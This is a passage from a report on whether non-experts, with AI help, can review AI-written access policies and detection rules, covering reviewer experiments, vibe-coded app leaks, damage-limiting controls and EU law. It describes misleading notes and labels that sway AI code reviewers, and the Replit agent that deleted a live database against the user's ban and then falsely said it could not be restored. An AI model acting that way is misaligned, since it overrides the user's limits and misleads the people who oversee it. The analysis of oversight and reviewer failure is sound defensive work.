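| Mistral Small 3 | 30 | 9 higher |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 26 | 28 |
| GPT 5.2 | 21 | 9 higher |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 28 |

Compared with a neutral prompt, the sentence about delays lowered the hit rate by 25 points on average, while the warning about breaches made almost no difference. The "SAFE" label alone lowered the hit rate by 12 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 for Qwen3 Coder Next. GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 showed the opposite effect, mainly because they found fewer vulnerabilities when the label was "VULNERABLE".

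Alarming text didn't make the models better reviewers, because false alarms rose almost exactly as much as correct detections. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so flagging them at random would have been right about 50% of the time. The models' flags were right 49% to 55% of the time, depending on the prompt, so their reviews didn't help much.

This was a hard test, since a repaired function may differ from the vulnerable one by a single line, and the models had only ten words to explain each verdict. But some correct verdicts were lucky. In nine cases, GPT 5.2 correctly called a function vulnerable only after the prompt attributed it to a senior security engineer. Its explanation named the real fault in two of those cases and was clearly wrong in five.

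### Why an all-clear is riskier than an alarm

An AI reviewer rarely sees a rule by itself. It may also see a description by the AI that wrote the rule, or a message that the rule passed validation. Liu and Gao tested how models treat such claims by adding notes to vulnerable and repaired functions. Some notes were true, and others contained a false claim that a necessary safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

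False reassurance reduced accuracy more than false alarms did. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the code and 64% when given false reassurance. The drop was 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy on repaired functions in any of the eleven model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because it searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

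In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances. It could usually have disputed both, since it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false reassurances when the researchers asked it only to check the notes. The model looks for something when told it is missing, but has a reason to move on when told it is present.

Telling models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Rewording reassurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false reassurance by 18 points on one set of functions, but the gain on new functions was small enough to be chance. A separate step worked better, in which the model checked each note against the code before reviewing the function with the disproved notes marked as such. On 300 new pairs of functions, this step raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false reassurance from 54% to 66%.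 For another model, qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been chance.

These experiments used C and C++, but they suggest how to set up a review of the students' RulePilot rule. The rule had passed a test run, and its field name "self_addition_flag" suggests that it checks whether people add themselves. An AI reviewer that accepts the name and the test result as evidence that the rule works may miss that the field disappears halfway through. The reviewer would do better to check first whether the field still exists when the last line uses it.

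### Whether two reviewers are better than one

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two miss the same faults. If each misses 20% of faulty rules, 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated and 20% when they are identical. Between these extremes, the result depends on r, the correlation between their misses, which runs from 0 to 1. If each reviewer misses a share m of the faults,

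**share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)**

With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, both reviewers would miss 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%, of faulty rules. Out of 300 faulty rules, 36 would get past both, compared with 12 if their misses were unrelated.

Two reviewers who work independently can still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find. If half the faults are obvious ones that both reviewers always catch, and the other half are omissions that each reviewer misses 40% of the time, then each reviewer misses 20% of all faults. But 16% of the omissions get past both reviewers. That is 8% of all faults, twice the 4% expected if their misses were unrelated.

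AI reviewers may also miss the same things because they read the same request and may have learned from similar texts. If the request ties an Okta attack to a single source address, every reviewer may treat that condition as intended. Using the same model to write and review a rule may make this worse. Each of Blain and Noiseux's models reviewed only its own programs, so their results don't show whether another model would have caught the remaining 19.

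Running the same AI reviewer several times adds little. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) had AI judges decide whether the results of automated security tests showed a real weakness. When they gave the same judge the same cases ten times, only 1.8% of verdicts changed, so a judge that missed a weakness once would usually miss it again.

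Larger panels didn't do better in their study either. The best single judge recognised 97% of 31 weaknesses, while a panel of six recognised 55%. Agreement within panels of three varied widely with the choice of models, from a kappa of 0.55 to 0.88, so high agreement may only mean that the judges were similar. The percentages are uncertain because the automated checks that supplied the correct answers for these 31 cases can be wrong.

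The method of combining reviewers' verdicts also matters. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each catches 40% of faulty rules and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If it takes two objections to reject a rule, the panel catches only 35% of faulty rules, fewer than one reviewer alone. If it takes one objection, the panel catches 78% of faulty rules but also rejects 27% of sound ones.

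### What the non-expert adds when two AI reviewers disagree

An organisation could let two AI reviewers decide the cases on which they agree and send the rest to the person who asked for the rule. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 80% of faulty rules and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If 300 of 1,000 rules are faulty, both reviewers approve 12 faulty rules and both reject 7 sound ones. They disagree about 96 faulty rules and 126 sound ones, so 222 rules go back to the people who asked for them.

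| Who decides the 222 disputed rules | Faulty rules approved | Sound rules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the organisation rejects them all | 12 | 133 |
| A non-expert who guesses | 60 | 70 |
| A non-expert who rejects 70% of the faulty and 20% of the sound ones | 41 | 32 |

A single AI reviewer working alone would also approve 60 faulty rules and reject 70 sound ones, so adding a second reviewer brings no benefit if the non-expert can only guess. The better non-expert in the last row still approves more faulty rules than a policy of rejecting every disputed rule, but also approves about 100 sound rules that the policy would reject. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT contributed in much the same way.

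Whether the ward manager can do better than guess depends on what the AI reviewers disagree about. If one says the nurse policy lets Amina open Omar's record and the other says it doesn't, the hospital can check by running the request. If both agree that Amina can open the record but disagree about whether she should be able to, the manager is the right person to decide. The manager may also know relevant facts about the hospital, such as whether the backup program retries old passwords at night.

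In a dispute about attackers, one reviewer might object that the failed-login rule misses password spraying, and the other might reply that spraying is a separate attack that needs its own rule. Both could be right. The manager can ask whether such a rule exists, but if nobody knows, the dispute should go to a security specialist. If no specialist is available, rejecting the rule isn't obviously safer, since a rule that catches some attacks may be better than none. The hospital could keep it and ask for a second rule that covers spraying.

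If both AI reviewers overlook spraying, they have no disagreement about it, so the manager never hears of it. The manager's knowledge of the hospital also goes unused when both reviewers assume that "ward" means the patient's current ward. Showing the manager some of the rules that both reviewers approved, as concrete cases, would give the manager a chance to use that knowledge.

### How far the comparison with more powerful AI goes

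The ward manager is in a similar position to people who may one day supervise AI systems more capable than any expert. Both depend on AI for knowledge they lack, and a fault may cause no visible trouble for a long time. Training AI on their approval can also reward work that merely looks right.

Much oversight research prepares for AI systems that might deliberately deceive their supervisors. The faulty policies and detection rules described so far can be explained without deception, by a request that leaves out a detail or a command that discards a field. A hospital can therefore benefit from an AI reviewer that would be inadequate against a system trying to hide faults. But a reviewer's success with ordinary mistakes is only weak evidence that it would catch deliberate sabotage.

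The hospital manager also has information that the AI lacks. The AI can explain Cedar and common attacks, but the manager knows who covers two wards at night. A good review has to pass information in both directions. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the AI systems had the whole story and the judges had none of it, so the experiment covered only the transfer from AI to human.

The biggest practical difference is that the hospital can often have an expert check whether approved policies are sound, which is impossible for work that is beyond every expert. A security engineer without time to review every policy could check a random 50 that the manager and the AI approved. If all 50 were sound, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the approved policies were faulty.

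It is harder to establish whether a detection rule works. A specialist can test it against known attacks, but it also has to catch variants that attackers haven't tried yet. Experts also make grading mistakes, as they did with the RulePilot rules that never raise an alert. A sandwiching experiment on detection rules would therefore need staged attacks as well as expert opinions, or it could count the experts' oversights as successes.

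## What has gone wrong in systems that non-experts built with AI

Millions of people already publish software that an AI system wrote for them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) cites more than eight million users and 100,000 new applications a day for one tool, Lovable. Security researchers have found thousands of such applications that exposed private data to strangers. Most of these cases involve the access rules of web databases, which outsiders can test from a browser. These cases show what AI-written security logic does in real use, but seldom whether anyone reviewed it first.

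### How row-level security works

Many AI app builders keep an app's data in Supabase, a hosted database service. The app runs in the visitor's browser and queries the database directly, using a key that any visitor can copy from the web page. Supabase's *Aikido* explains that the data is therefore only as safe as the app's row-level security, the database policies that control which table rows each user may read or change.

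Suppose the ward manager asks an AI to build an app in which nurses request sick leave. Each row of the table holds one request and the identity of the nurse who made it. A correct policy for reading the table could be:

```
ALTER TABLE leave_requests ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "Nurses see their own requests"
ON leave_requests FOR SELECT
USING (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The first line turns on row-level security. When someone tries to read the table, the database checks the condition after "USING" for each row and returns only the rows where it is true. Here, the logged-in user's ID must match the ID stored in the row.

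Not Elon, in *I Scanned 30 Lovable Apps This Month*, found a different condition in roughly 80% of the apps that used Supabase:

```
USING (auth.role() = 'authenticated')
```

This checks that the user has logged in but not whether the row is theirs, so every nurse can read every request. An even weaker policy has the condition "USING (true)", which also lets in people who haven't logged in. If the AI leaves out the line that switches on row-level security, the database ignores the policy.

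| Version | Amina reads her own request | Amina reads Ben's request | A stranger reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks ownership | Yes | No | No |
| Checks only login | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always true, or switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Amina may see the same page in all three versions, because the page normally fetches only her own requests from the database. The manager could log in as Ben and notice nothing wrong. To expose the fault, someone has to bypass the page and query the database directly, which takes a few minutes for a person who knows this is possible.

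The opposite mistake, turning on row-level security without writing a policy, is obvious because the database returns no rows and the page stays empty. A manager who then asks the AI to make the requests appear may get "USING (true)", which fills the page by letting every user the policy applies to see every row.

### Apps that gave strangers their users' data

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a public list of software vulnerabilities, covers sites that Lovable generated up to April 2025. Insufficient row-level security let attackers read or change any table in the sites' databases without logging in. The entry rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to the blog anintent, Matt Palmer, an engineer at Lovable's competitor Replit, had tested 1,645 Lovable apps and found that 170 (about 10%) leaked user data. Another engineer reproduced the attack with 15 lines of code.

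Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. That would make the person who asked for the app responsible for reviewing its security, even if they have never heard of row-level security.

KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes a much larger analysis from November 2026, in which Crissy Field, a Hamburg security company, and the newspaper Handelsblatt found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to anyone who opened the page, without a login. This can be intentional, as with a shop's product list. But the researchers could retrieve email addresses from 7,403 of the sites, though some of these addresses were public contacts or test data.

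An automatic classifier separated private from harmless data. It flagged about 4,000 apps at a confidence threshold of 85%, according to Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*. If the classifier's confidence is accurate, no more than about 600 of those should be false alarms. Ganglani gives the share as 15.9% of all the Supabase apps, but 4,000 is about 12% of them. The 15.9% figure fits the 24,664 apps that sent records on opening.

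One forum exposed over 80,000 profiles and more than 200,000 chat messages. Elsewhere, the researchers found over 1,000 records with passport numbers. They used only the key that every visitor's browser receives.

The published findings don't show whether the people who built these apps reviewed them badly or not at all, because the researchers examined the apps and not how people had made them. Lovable runs a quick scan when someone publishes an app, which looks for missing access rules among other things. A more thorough scan runs only if the user starts it. According to KIberblick, Lovable doesn't promise complete security from either scan. Like Cedar's validator, a scanner has no information about what the owner meant to keep private.

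Symbiotic Security's *Your Lovable App Is Probably Exposed* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which researcher Taimur Khan found an app with a reversed access check. It blocked real users and let attackers read the records of more than 18,000 people, including minors. Trying the app once with a login and once without would probably have revealed both faults. Symbiotic Security sells a scanner for such apps.

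Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and vote, had a similar fault in early 2026. Its founder said that AI had built the whole product and that he hadn't written any code. According to wiwi (2026), in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*, the security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and change the entire database. It held 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. With the tokens, a stranger could have posted as any agent on the site.

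The founder wrote no code but may have read some, and a review that included one query without a login would have found the problem. He also ran a technology company, so he was not new to software. He probably lacked two specific pieces of knowledge, that the key in the web page is public and that the database needs its own rules.

### Apps that anyone could open

Some apps were exposed because nobody had restricted access to them, rather than because a policy was faulty. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that a survey by the security company RedAccess found 380,000 publicly reachable apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. On some of these platforms, apps were public unless their creators changed the setting.

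Press reports disagree about the number. ProPakistani's *Thousands of AI-Made Apps are Leaking Personal Data Online* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, says 5,000 apps lacked proper protection and about 40% of those exposed sensitive information. That would be 2,000 apps, or 0.5% of the 380,000 instead of 1.3%.

A sharing setting also exposed apps built with Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The security company Claroc found 35,578 that opened without a login (Popular AI, 2026, *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*). Many were harmless, but they included a hospital's staff roster and a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care. Someone who builds a roster for colleagues may think the link is private because they sent it to no one else. A reviewer who read the app's code line by line would have missed the problem, because the setting is not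 in the code.

RedAccess came across the apps while researching shadow AI for its customers. Shadow AI is AI tools, and things built with them, that people use at work without the organisation's knowledge or approval. It is a problem for the proposal that experts should approve all security-critical logic. A hospital can require a security engineer to sign off every app, but the engineer can't review a roster app that a ward manager published without telling IT.

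The most widely quoted figures on shadow AI come from the 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* by IBM, which sells security products and services. It found that 20% of the organisations it studied had suffered a breach involving shadow AI. Average breach costs were about $670,000 higher at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none. All the organisations in the sample had already had a breach, so the 20% is not the chance that shadow AI will cause a breach at a typical company. It also covers any unapproved use of AI, such as pasting customer data into a chatbot, so the share that involved home-made apps or rules is unknown.

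Expert builders make such mistakes too. In April 2026, a researcher showed that anyone with a free Lovable account could reach other users' source code, database passwords and conversations with the AI. Projects remained exposed for 48 days after the researcher first reported the flaw, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Lovable said it had accidentally reopened access to the conversations of public projects in February, while reorganising its permissions, according to wiwi. The flaw was in the platform, so no customer could have found it by reviewing their own app.

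### An audit of 200 randomly chosen apps

Leaks that make the news are the worst cases. Deng and colleagues give a better picture of an ordinary vibe-coded app because they audited 200 chosen at random. To find them, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project, then removed projects that were tiny, huge or barely documented. They kept a project only if AI had made the first version and at least 90% of all changes and lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, and the 200 came from the 984 that were web applications people could visit.

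Two AI coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, examined every app and produced 11,150 reports of flaws. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125. Another AI agent then checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried a harmless attack on the live site. Two of the researchers reviewed the 1,287 that remained and kept a flaw only if both considered it exploitable.

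After checking removed 44% of the merged reports, 1,186 flaws remained. Someone who relied on the AI auditors alone would therefore have spent a lot of time on reported flaws that didn't hold up. To see what the audit had missed, two outside security researchers independently reviewed 20 of the projects and found nothing new. With a sample that small, the audit could still have missed up to about 15%.

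Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed flaw. Access control was the most common problem, with 339 flaws across 64% of the apps. The researchers rated 79% of these flaws as high or critical. Most were in the part of the app that runs on the server, which users never see.

In one app, the AI had written a note to add the password check later and never added it. Anyone who entered a registered email address could log in with any password. The builder presumably tested the login with the right password, and it worked. Typing a wrong password would have exposed the fault and required no technical knowledge.

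Other flaws would be much harder for a non-expert to find. In another app, the AI added a key check for a new group of functions but left 11 older ones unprotected. To find this flaw, a reviewer has to know that the older functions exist and can be called from outside the app.

The researchers attribute 63% of the flaws to missing knowledge, where neither the AI nor the user recognised what security required. Only nine flaws came from unsafe instructions, though many instructions leave no trace in a project. Another 100 (8%) arose when the AI removed an error by weakening a protection, much as it might fill the empty leave page by opening the table to everyone. In these cases, the user's request to fix an error made the app less secure.

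The study can't show how much worse non-experts do, because it doesn't record who built each app. Many people who use Claude Code are professional programmers. The 90% AI-written criterion shows that people changed little of the code, but they could have read and approved it.

Users can sometimes put a reviewer's knowledge into the request itself. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had two AI agents build 100 apps each from a plain description, and again with an added paragraph of security requirements. One requirement was to make sure that users can act only on their own resources. A ward manager could paste in the same paragraph without understanding it. The paragraph reduced the findings of automatic scanners by about a third, though nobody confirmed that the findings were real vulnerabilities. It also roughly doubled the number of outside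 software packages the apps relied on, and these can have flaws of their own.

### The agent that deleted a live database

The best-known failure of an automated action happened in July 2025, when Replit's AI agent deleted an app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building the app with the agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

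Lemkin hadn't approved the command. His ban existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing in the platform stopped the command or held it until he agreed. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one. With that separation, the same command would have destroyed test data instead of live data.

The agent's false statement about recovery also matters for review, because a less experienced user could have believed it and given up. Lemkin found out the statement was false by trying the restoration, not by judging how convincing the agent's explanation was.

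### Why lists of incidents can't give a rate

The number of incidents that become public depends on how many items are in use (n), the share that are faulty (p), and the chance that a fault becomes publicly known (d):

**expected public incidents = n × p × d**

A list of incidents can't show how often AI-written systems are faulty, because the number of incidents also depends on how often faults become public. Suppose organisations run 10,000 AI-written access policies and 10,000 AI-written detection rules, and 30% of each are faulty. If 1% of the faulty policies become public, the list will contain about 30. If only one in 10,000 faulty detection rules becomes public, the list will probably contain none. Someone comparing the two counts would conclude that AI is good at writing detection rules, although the error rates are the same.

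Surveys that count everything they checked do better, because they supply n. Their results still range from 1% to 64%.

| Who checked | Items checked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedAccess | 380,000 public items from four platforms | Sensitive corporate data | 1.3% |
| UpGuard | About 300,000 websites that use Supabase | Readable personal data | 3% |
| Palmer | 1,645 Lovable apps | Leaking user data | 10% |
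| Crissy Field | 34,545 Lovable apps that use Supabase | Probably private data | 12% |
| Deng and colleagues | 200 live web apps | An exploitable access-control flaw | 64% |

UpGuard, which sells security monitoring, published its survey in September 2026. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* explains that UpGuard requested a table called "users" from each website's database. UpGuard could read tables in 16,326 databases, 9,104 of which held personal data. It could have missed databases that kept private data in a table with another name. According to Loupia's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (2026), UpGuard blames AI coding agents. But people also write Supabase apps by hand, so the 3% isn't a rate for AI-built apps.

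A wider definition can push the figure close to 100%. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) counted a site if it had any finding, and about half of the findings were low severity or informational. Only 173 sites (16%) had a critical one. Nearly every organisation that publishes these counts sells security checks or competes with the platform it criticises, so it benefits from alarming totals. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason to check what each one includes.

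Surveys from outside can also miss a lot. A table that checks only for a login returns nothing to a scanner that hasn't logged in, so it looks safe even if anyone can create an account and read everything. RowShield's *Free Supabase Security Probe*, a page for a commercial scanner, notes that a test from outside can't read the policies, so it can't detect a policy that is always true. This may partly explain why Deng and colleagues, who could read the code, found so many more apps with faults.

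The surveys also don't show that AI made matters worse. In 2024, before the term "vibe coding" existed, a research team found 125 million exposed records across some 900 websites whose development teams had got the access rules wrong. The sites used Firebase, a Google service that also lets apps query their database directly. Willison (2024) reports in *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability* that only 24% of the site owners the team contacted fixed the problem. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to scan apps built by people and apps built by AI for the same purposes.

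None of the surveys recorded which apps somebody had checked before publication, or what that person knew, so they lack the figure most relevant to review, which is how often checked apps still expose data. If 12% of Lovable's Supabase apps expose private data, the share among apps whose owners looked at the access rules could be 2%, which would be a strong argument for review by non-experts, or 11%, which would be a strong argument against relying on it.

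### Detection rules that fail without an incident

No public incident seems to involve an AI-written detection rule that missed an attack. This is weak evidence that the rules work, because outsiders cannot read or test rules that run inside an organisation's own systems, whereas they can find an open database with a browser.

A missed attack may also go undiscovered, or be found months later because stolen data turns up for sale. Investigators then want to know how the attackers got in and what they took. If they find that no alert fired, the cause could be a faulty rule, logs that never arrived, or the lack of a rule for that kind of attack. Even if they identify a faulty rule, the organisation may have no record of whether an analyst or an AI assistant wrote it. It also has little reason to publish the details, because doing so would embarrass its security team and show attackers what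 it can't detect.

The failures of detection logic that become public are the ones that cause obvious disruption. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update to the detection content of the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The company's validator had passed the update. AI-written rules were not involved.

The closest public examples of silent failure are the RulePilot rules that can never raise an alert. We know about them only because researchers published the rules in full.

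## How much review must catch when the platform limits the damage

A reviewer who misses most faults may be good enough if the faults do little damage. If an automation that emails a weekly list of empty beds leaves out a ward, somebody will notice within days, and the hospital loses a few minutes of staff time. Having a security engineer review that automation would take more time than the mistake wastes. Supporters of review by non-experts can therefore argue that organisations should focus less on perfecting reviewers and more on limiting the damage mistakes can do.

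How far this argument goes depends on how much harm a missed fault does each day and how long it lasts:

**expected loss = n × p(1 − h) × harm per day × days until discovery**

Here n is the number of items the AI writes, p is the share that are faulty and h is the share of faulty items that the reviewer catches. Suppose the AI writes a hospital 100 items of each of three kinds, with p = 0.3 and h = 0.4, so 18 faulty items of each kind pass review. The other figures are also invented.

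| | Harm per day, per faulty item | Days until discovery | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | $5 | 7 | $630 |
| Customer database policy | $200 | 90 | $324,000 |
| Detection rule | $100 | 1,000 | $1,800,000 |

A faulty detection rule does half as much harm per day as a faulty database policy, but the total loss is more than five times as high because the fault goes unnoticed for longer. An employee or auditor may notice that a policy lets too many people in, but a rule that misses attacks looks normal until an attack succeeds.

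The figures for the detection rule assume that the attack it should catch happens once every 1,000 days on average, and that missing it costs an extra $100,000, or an average of $100 a day. Suppose only a successful attack reveals the fault. If the attack were ten times rarer, the harm would fall to $10 a day, but the fault would last ten times longer. So each faulty rule eventually misses one attack on the hospital, however rare attacks are, as long as the rule stays in use. The cost is higher if nobody traces the first attack back to the rule.

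The same formula gives the hit rate a hospital needs. If it will accept a loss of B for each kind of item,

**h = 1 − B / (n × p × harm per day × days until discovery)**

With B = $50,000, the reports need no review, because all 30 faulty ones together would cost only $1,050. But reviewers would have to catch 91% of the faulty database policies and 98% of the faulty detection rules. No group of marketing staff or developers in the earlier experiments found faults at rates that high without a special tool.

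The hospital could lower the required hit rate by limiting the damage. Suppose narrower permissions cut the harm from a faulty database policy to $50 a day, and a monthly check finds every such policy within 30 days. The expected loss is then $45,000 without any review. If the hospital also stages attacks every month and these expose every faulty detection rule, reviewers need to catch only 44% of the faulty rules. But if the staged attacks expose only half of them, the other half remain until a real attack, and the required hit rate rises to 97%.

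An average can hide much larger individual losses, though. One leak of patient records could cost far more than $324,000, and the disclosure can't be undone. Harm also doesn't build up evenly over time. Someone who finds an open database can copy it in minutes, so finding the fault after 30 days instead of 90 may prevent very little harm.

### Controls that make mistakes cheaper

Cedar refuses every request that no policy permits, a rule called deny by default, and AWS's *Policy Overview* applies the same rule to AI agents. If the AI leaves out a permission, it does little harm to security, and complaints reveal the omission within days instead of months. The web databases that leaked private data had the opposite default and answered any query when row-level security was missing.

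Deny by default doesn't help when a policy permits too much, such as the nurse policy with "hospital" instead of "ward". Detection rules have no equivalent safeguard, since an attack that matches no rule raises no alert.

Narrow permissions reduce the harm per day. The hospital could run its account-locking script under a login that can't disable the accounts of surgeons on duty, and stop the script once it has locked five accounts in an hour. An attacker could still abuse it, but couldn't lock out a whole department. DIGIT reports similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which says AI agents should always run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts the files and networks they can reach. For particularly risky activities, the NCSC recommends an environment with no outside connection and tools downloaded in advance.

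Expiry dates limit how long a fault can last. They suit permissions, because a nurse who loses access too early will complain. When a "forbid" policy expires, however, the access it blocked becomes possible again. If the hospital retired every detection rule after a year, the expected loss from each faulty one would fall from $100,000 to about $31,000, but the working rules would also disappear, without any visible sign. Setting a date to retest each detection rule would be better. AWS says its agent policies don't support date and time comparisons, so somebody would have to remove an expired policy by hand or schedule its removal.

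Rollback (returning to an earlier version) shortens the repair but not the time it takes to discover the fault. For the detection rule, that time makes up nearly all of the 1,000 days.

Expert approval catches more faults, and an organisation can reserve it for the items where a missed fault costs most. Suppose a security engineer catches 90% of faults but has time to review only one of the three groups of 100. Compared with the reviewer who catches 40%, the engineer would save about $525 on the reports, $270,000 on the database policies or $1.5 million on the detection rules.

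### Running a policy without enforcing it

Log-only mode, also called report-only mode, records what a new policy would have done without enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes one version for AI agents. Each policy is either active or log-only. The system evaluates both kinds on every real request, but only the active policies decide the outcome.

Suppose a shop's AI agent may give refunds below $500, and somebody adds a policy that forbids refunds of $100 or more. In log-only mode, a $450 refund still goes through, but the log records that the new policy would have blocked it. AWS counts these "decision flips", so the shop can see that the new limit would stop legitimate refunds. The shop can then correct the policy or activate it. It can also switch an active policy back to log-only mode, which takes effect within seconds.

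AWS gives the example of a filter that blocks a message when a model's confidence that it is violent exceeds a threshold. The owner starts in log-only mode with a threshold of 0.7, collects scores from days or weeks of real traffic, and labels a sample of the messages before choosing the final threshold. Most people could do the labelling, since it only requires judging whether a message is violent.

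Log-only mode is much better at finding policies that block too much than policies that allow too much. According to AWS, a sustained count of zero flips means that activating the policy won't block current traffic. But suppose the AI writes a permission for refunds below $5,000 instead of $500. Unless somebody requests a refund of $500 or more during the trial, the count stays at zero, just as it would for a harmless policy. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* recommends the mode to avoid "unintended denials", which users would have complained about anyway.

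Log-only mode can also create faults. A "forbid" policy in this mode blocks nothing, so an owner who returns one to log-only mode because of complaints removes the ban. AWS also uses the name LOG_ONLY for a second setting, which covers a whole set of policies and makes the system ignore every denial, including those from active policies. Someone who means to test one policy but changes this setting by mistake switches off the whole set, and nobody complains because nobody loses access.

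AWS tests each log-only policy alongside the active policies but not alongside other log-only ones, so a conflict between two new log-only policies stays hidden until one of them becomes active. Policies are also active by default, so a non-expert has to know about log-only mode to benefit from it.

A detection rule can run in a similar mode, recording matches without alerting anyone. Like a replay on old logs, this exposes false alarms but not missed attacks.

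### Who decides which rules need an expert

Sending only high-risk items to an expert requires somebody to recognise them. The requester usually knows what an item is for, but the risk depends on what it can access or allow. Requests that sound harmless can therefore be high-risk. An automation that lists empty hospital beds may use a login that can read every patient's record. If a rule is changed to ignore failed logins from the backup program, and it identifies that program by a name anyone can copy, an attacker can use the name to guess passwords without triggering the rule.

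Companies have trouble with a similar task under the EU's AI Act, which requires them to work out whether an AI system is high-risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that calling a system "just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis, and finds that most teams have opinions about the risk category but few have a written policy or an approved decision.

Sorting mistakes can undo much of the benefit of expert review. Suppose 30 of 100 detection rules are faulty, and all 100 should go to an engineer who catches 90% of faults. If requesters label ten of the rules low-risk and send them to a reviewer who catches only 40%, the number of faulty rules that pass rises from 3 to 4.5 on average. The number is higher if requesters are more likely to mislabel faulty rules, because the same misunderstanding can cause both the fault and the wrong label.

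A platform could do part of the sorting from facts that don't depend on the requester's description. It could use a solver to find Cedar policies that widen access, and check whether an automation can disable accounts or a change adds an exception to a detection rule. A security engineer could define the low-risk conditions once and have the platform send anything that doesn't clearly meet them to an expert. Somebody would still have to tell the platform which data is sensitive, and the hospital roster that its builder shared by an open link would never have reached the platform.

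### What law and official guidance require of reviewers

The current text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design each high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems, with exceptions for police and border control.

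The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", support them, monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months.

If these articles applied to an AI that writes security rules, a hospital could probably defend having a ward manager review the nurse policy, since the manager knows who needs which records. It would struggle to defend having the same manager review the failed-login rule. But neither article defines competence or sets the share of faults a reviewer should catch. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias has the same limits as other warnings.

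Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites delays in the technical standards as one reason. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. Organisations that use AI, high-risk or not, previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The regulation now requires them only to take measures to support it.

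Most AI-written security logic will probably stay outside the high-risk rules even after those dates. For critical infrastructure, the Act covers "safety components", and its recital 55 excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity (*Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, ai-act-law.eu). The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system, similar to a SIEM, that monitors an electricity grid's networks for intrusions and alerts security staff. This system is not high-risk because it works independently of the systems that control the grid.

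The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the Commission's draft guidelines the same way in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. However, the Commission does class an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about shutting down parts of the grid. An automation that cut power in response to a suspected attack might therefore be covered, since its purpose would no longer be only cybersecurity. A finished Cedar policy or detection rule is a fixed text and probably not an AI system, so the law would apply, if at all, to the assistant that wrote it.

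Official guidance on AI-written code is broader but mostly doesn't bind private companies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) is for anyone who uses or oversees vibe coding, including staff responsible for compliance and data security. In Britain, the Home Office's engineering standard *SEGAS-00020 Use AI* requires "suitably qualified and experienced people" to review and approve AI-assisted code before it goes live. Under that wording, a ward manager could not be the only reviewer of an access policy.

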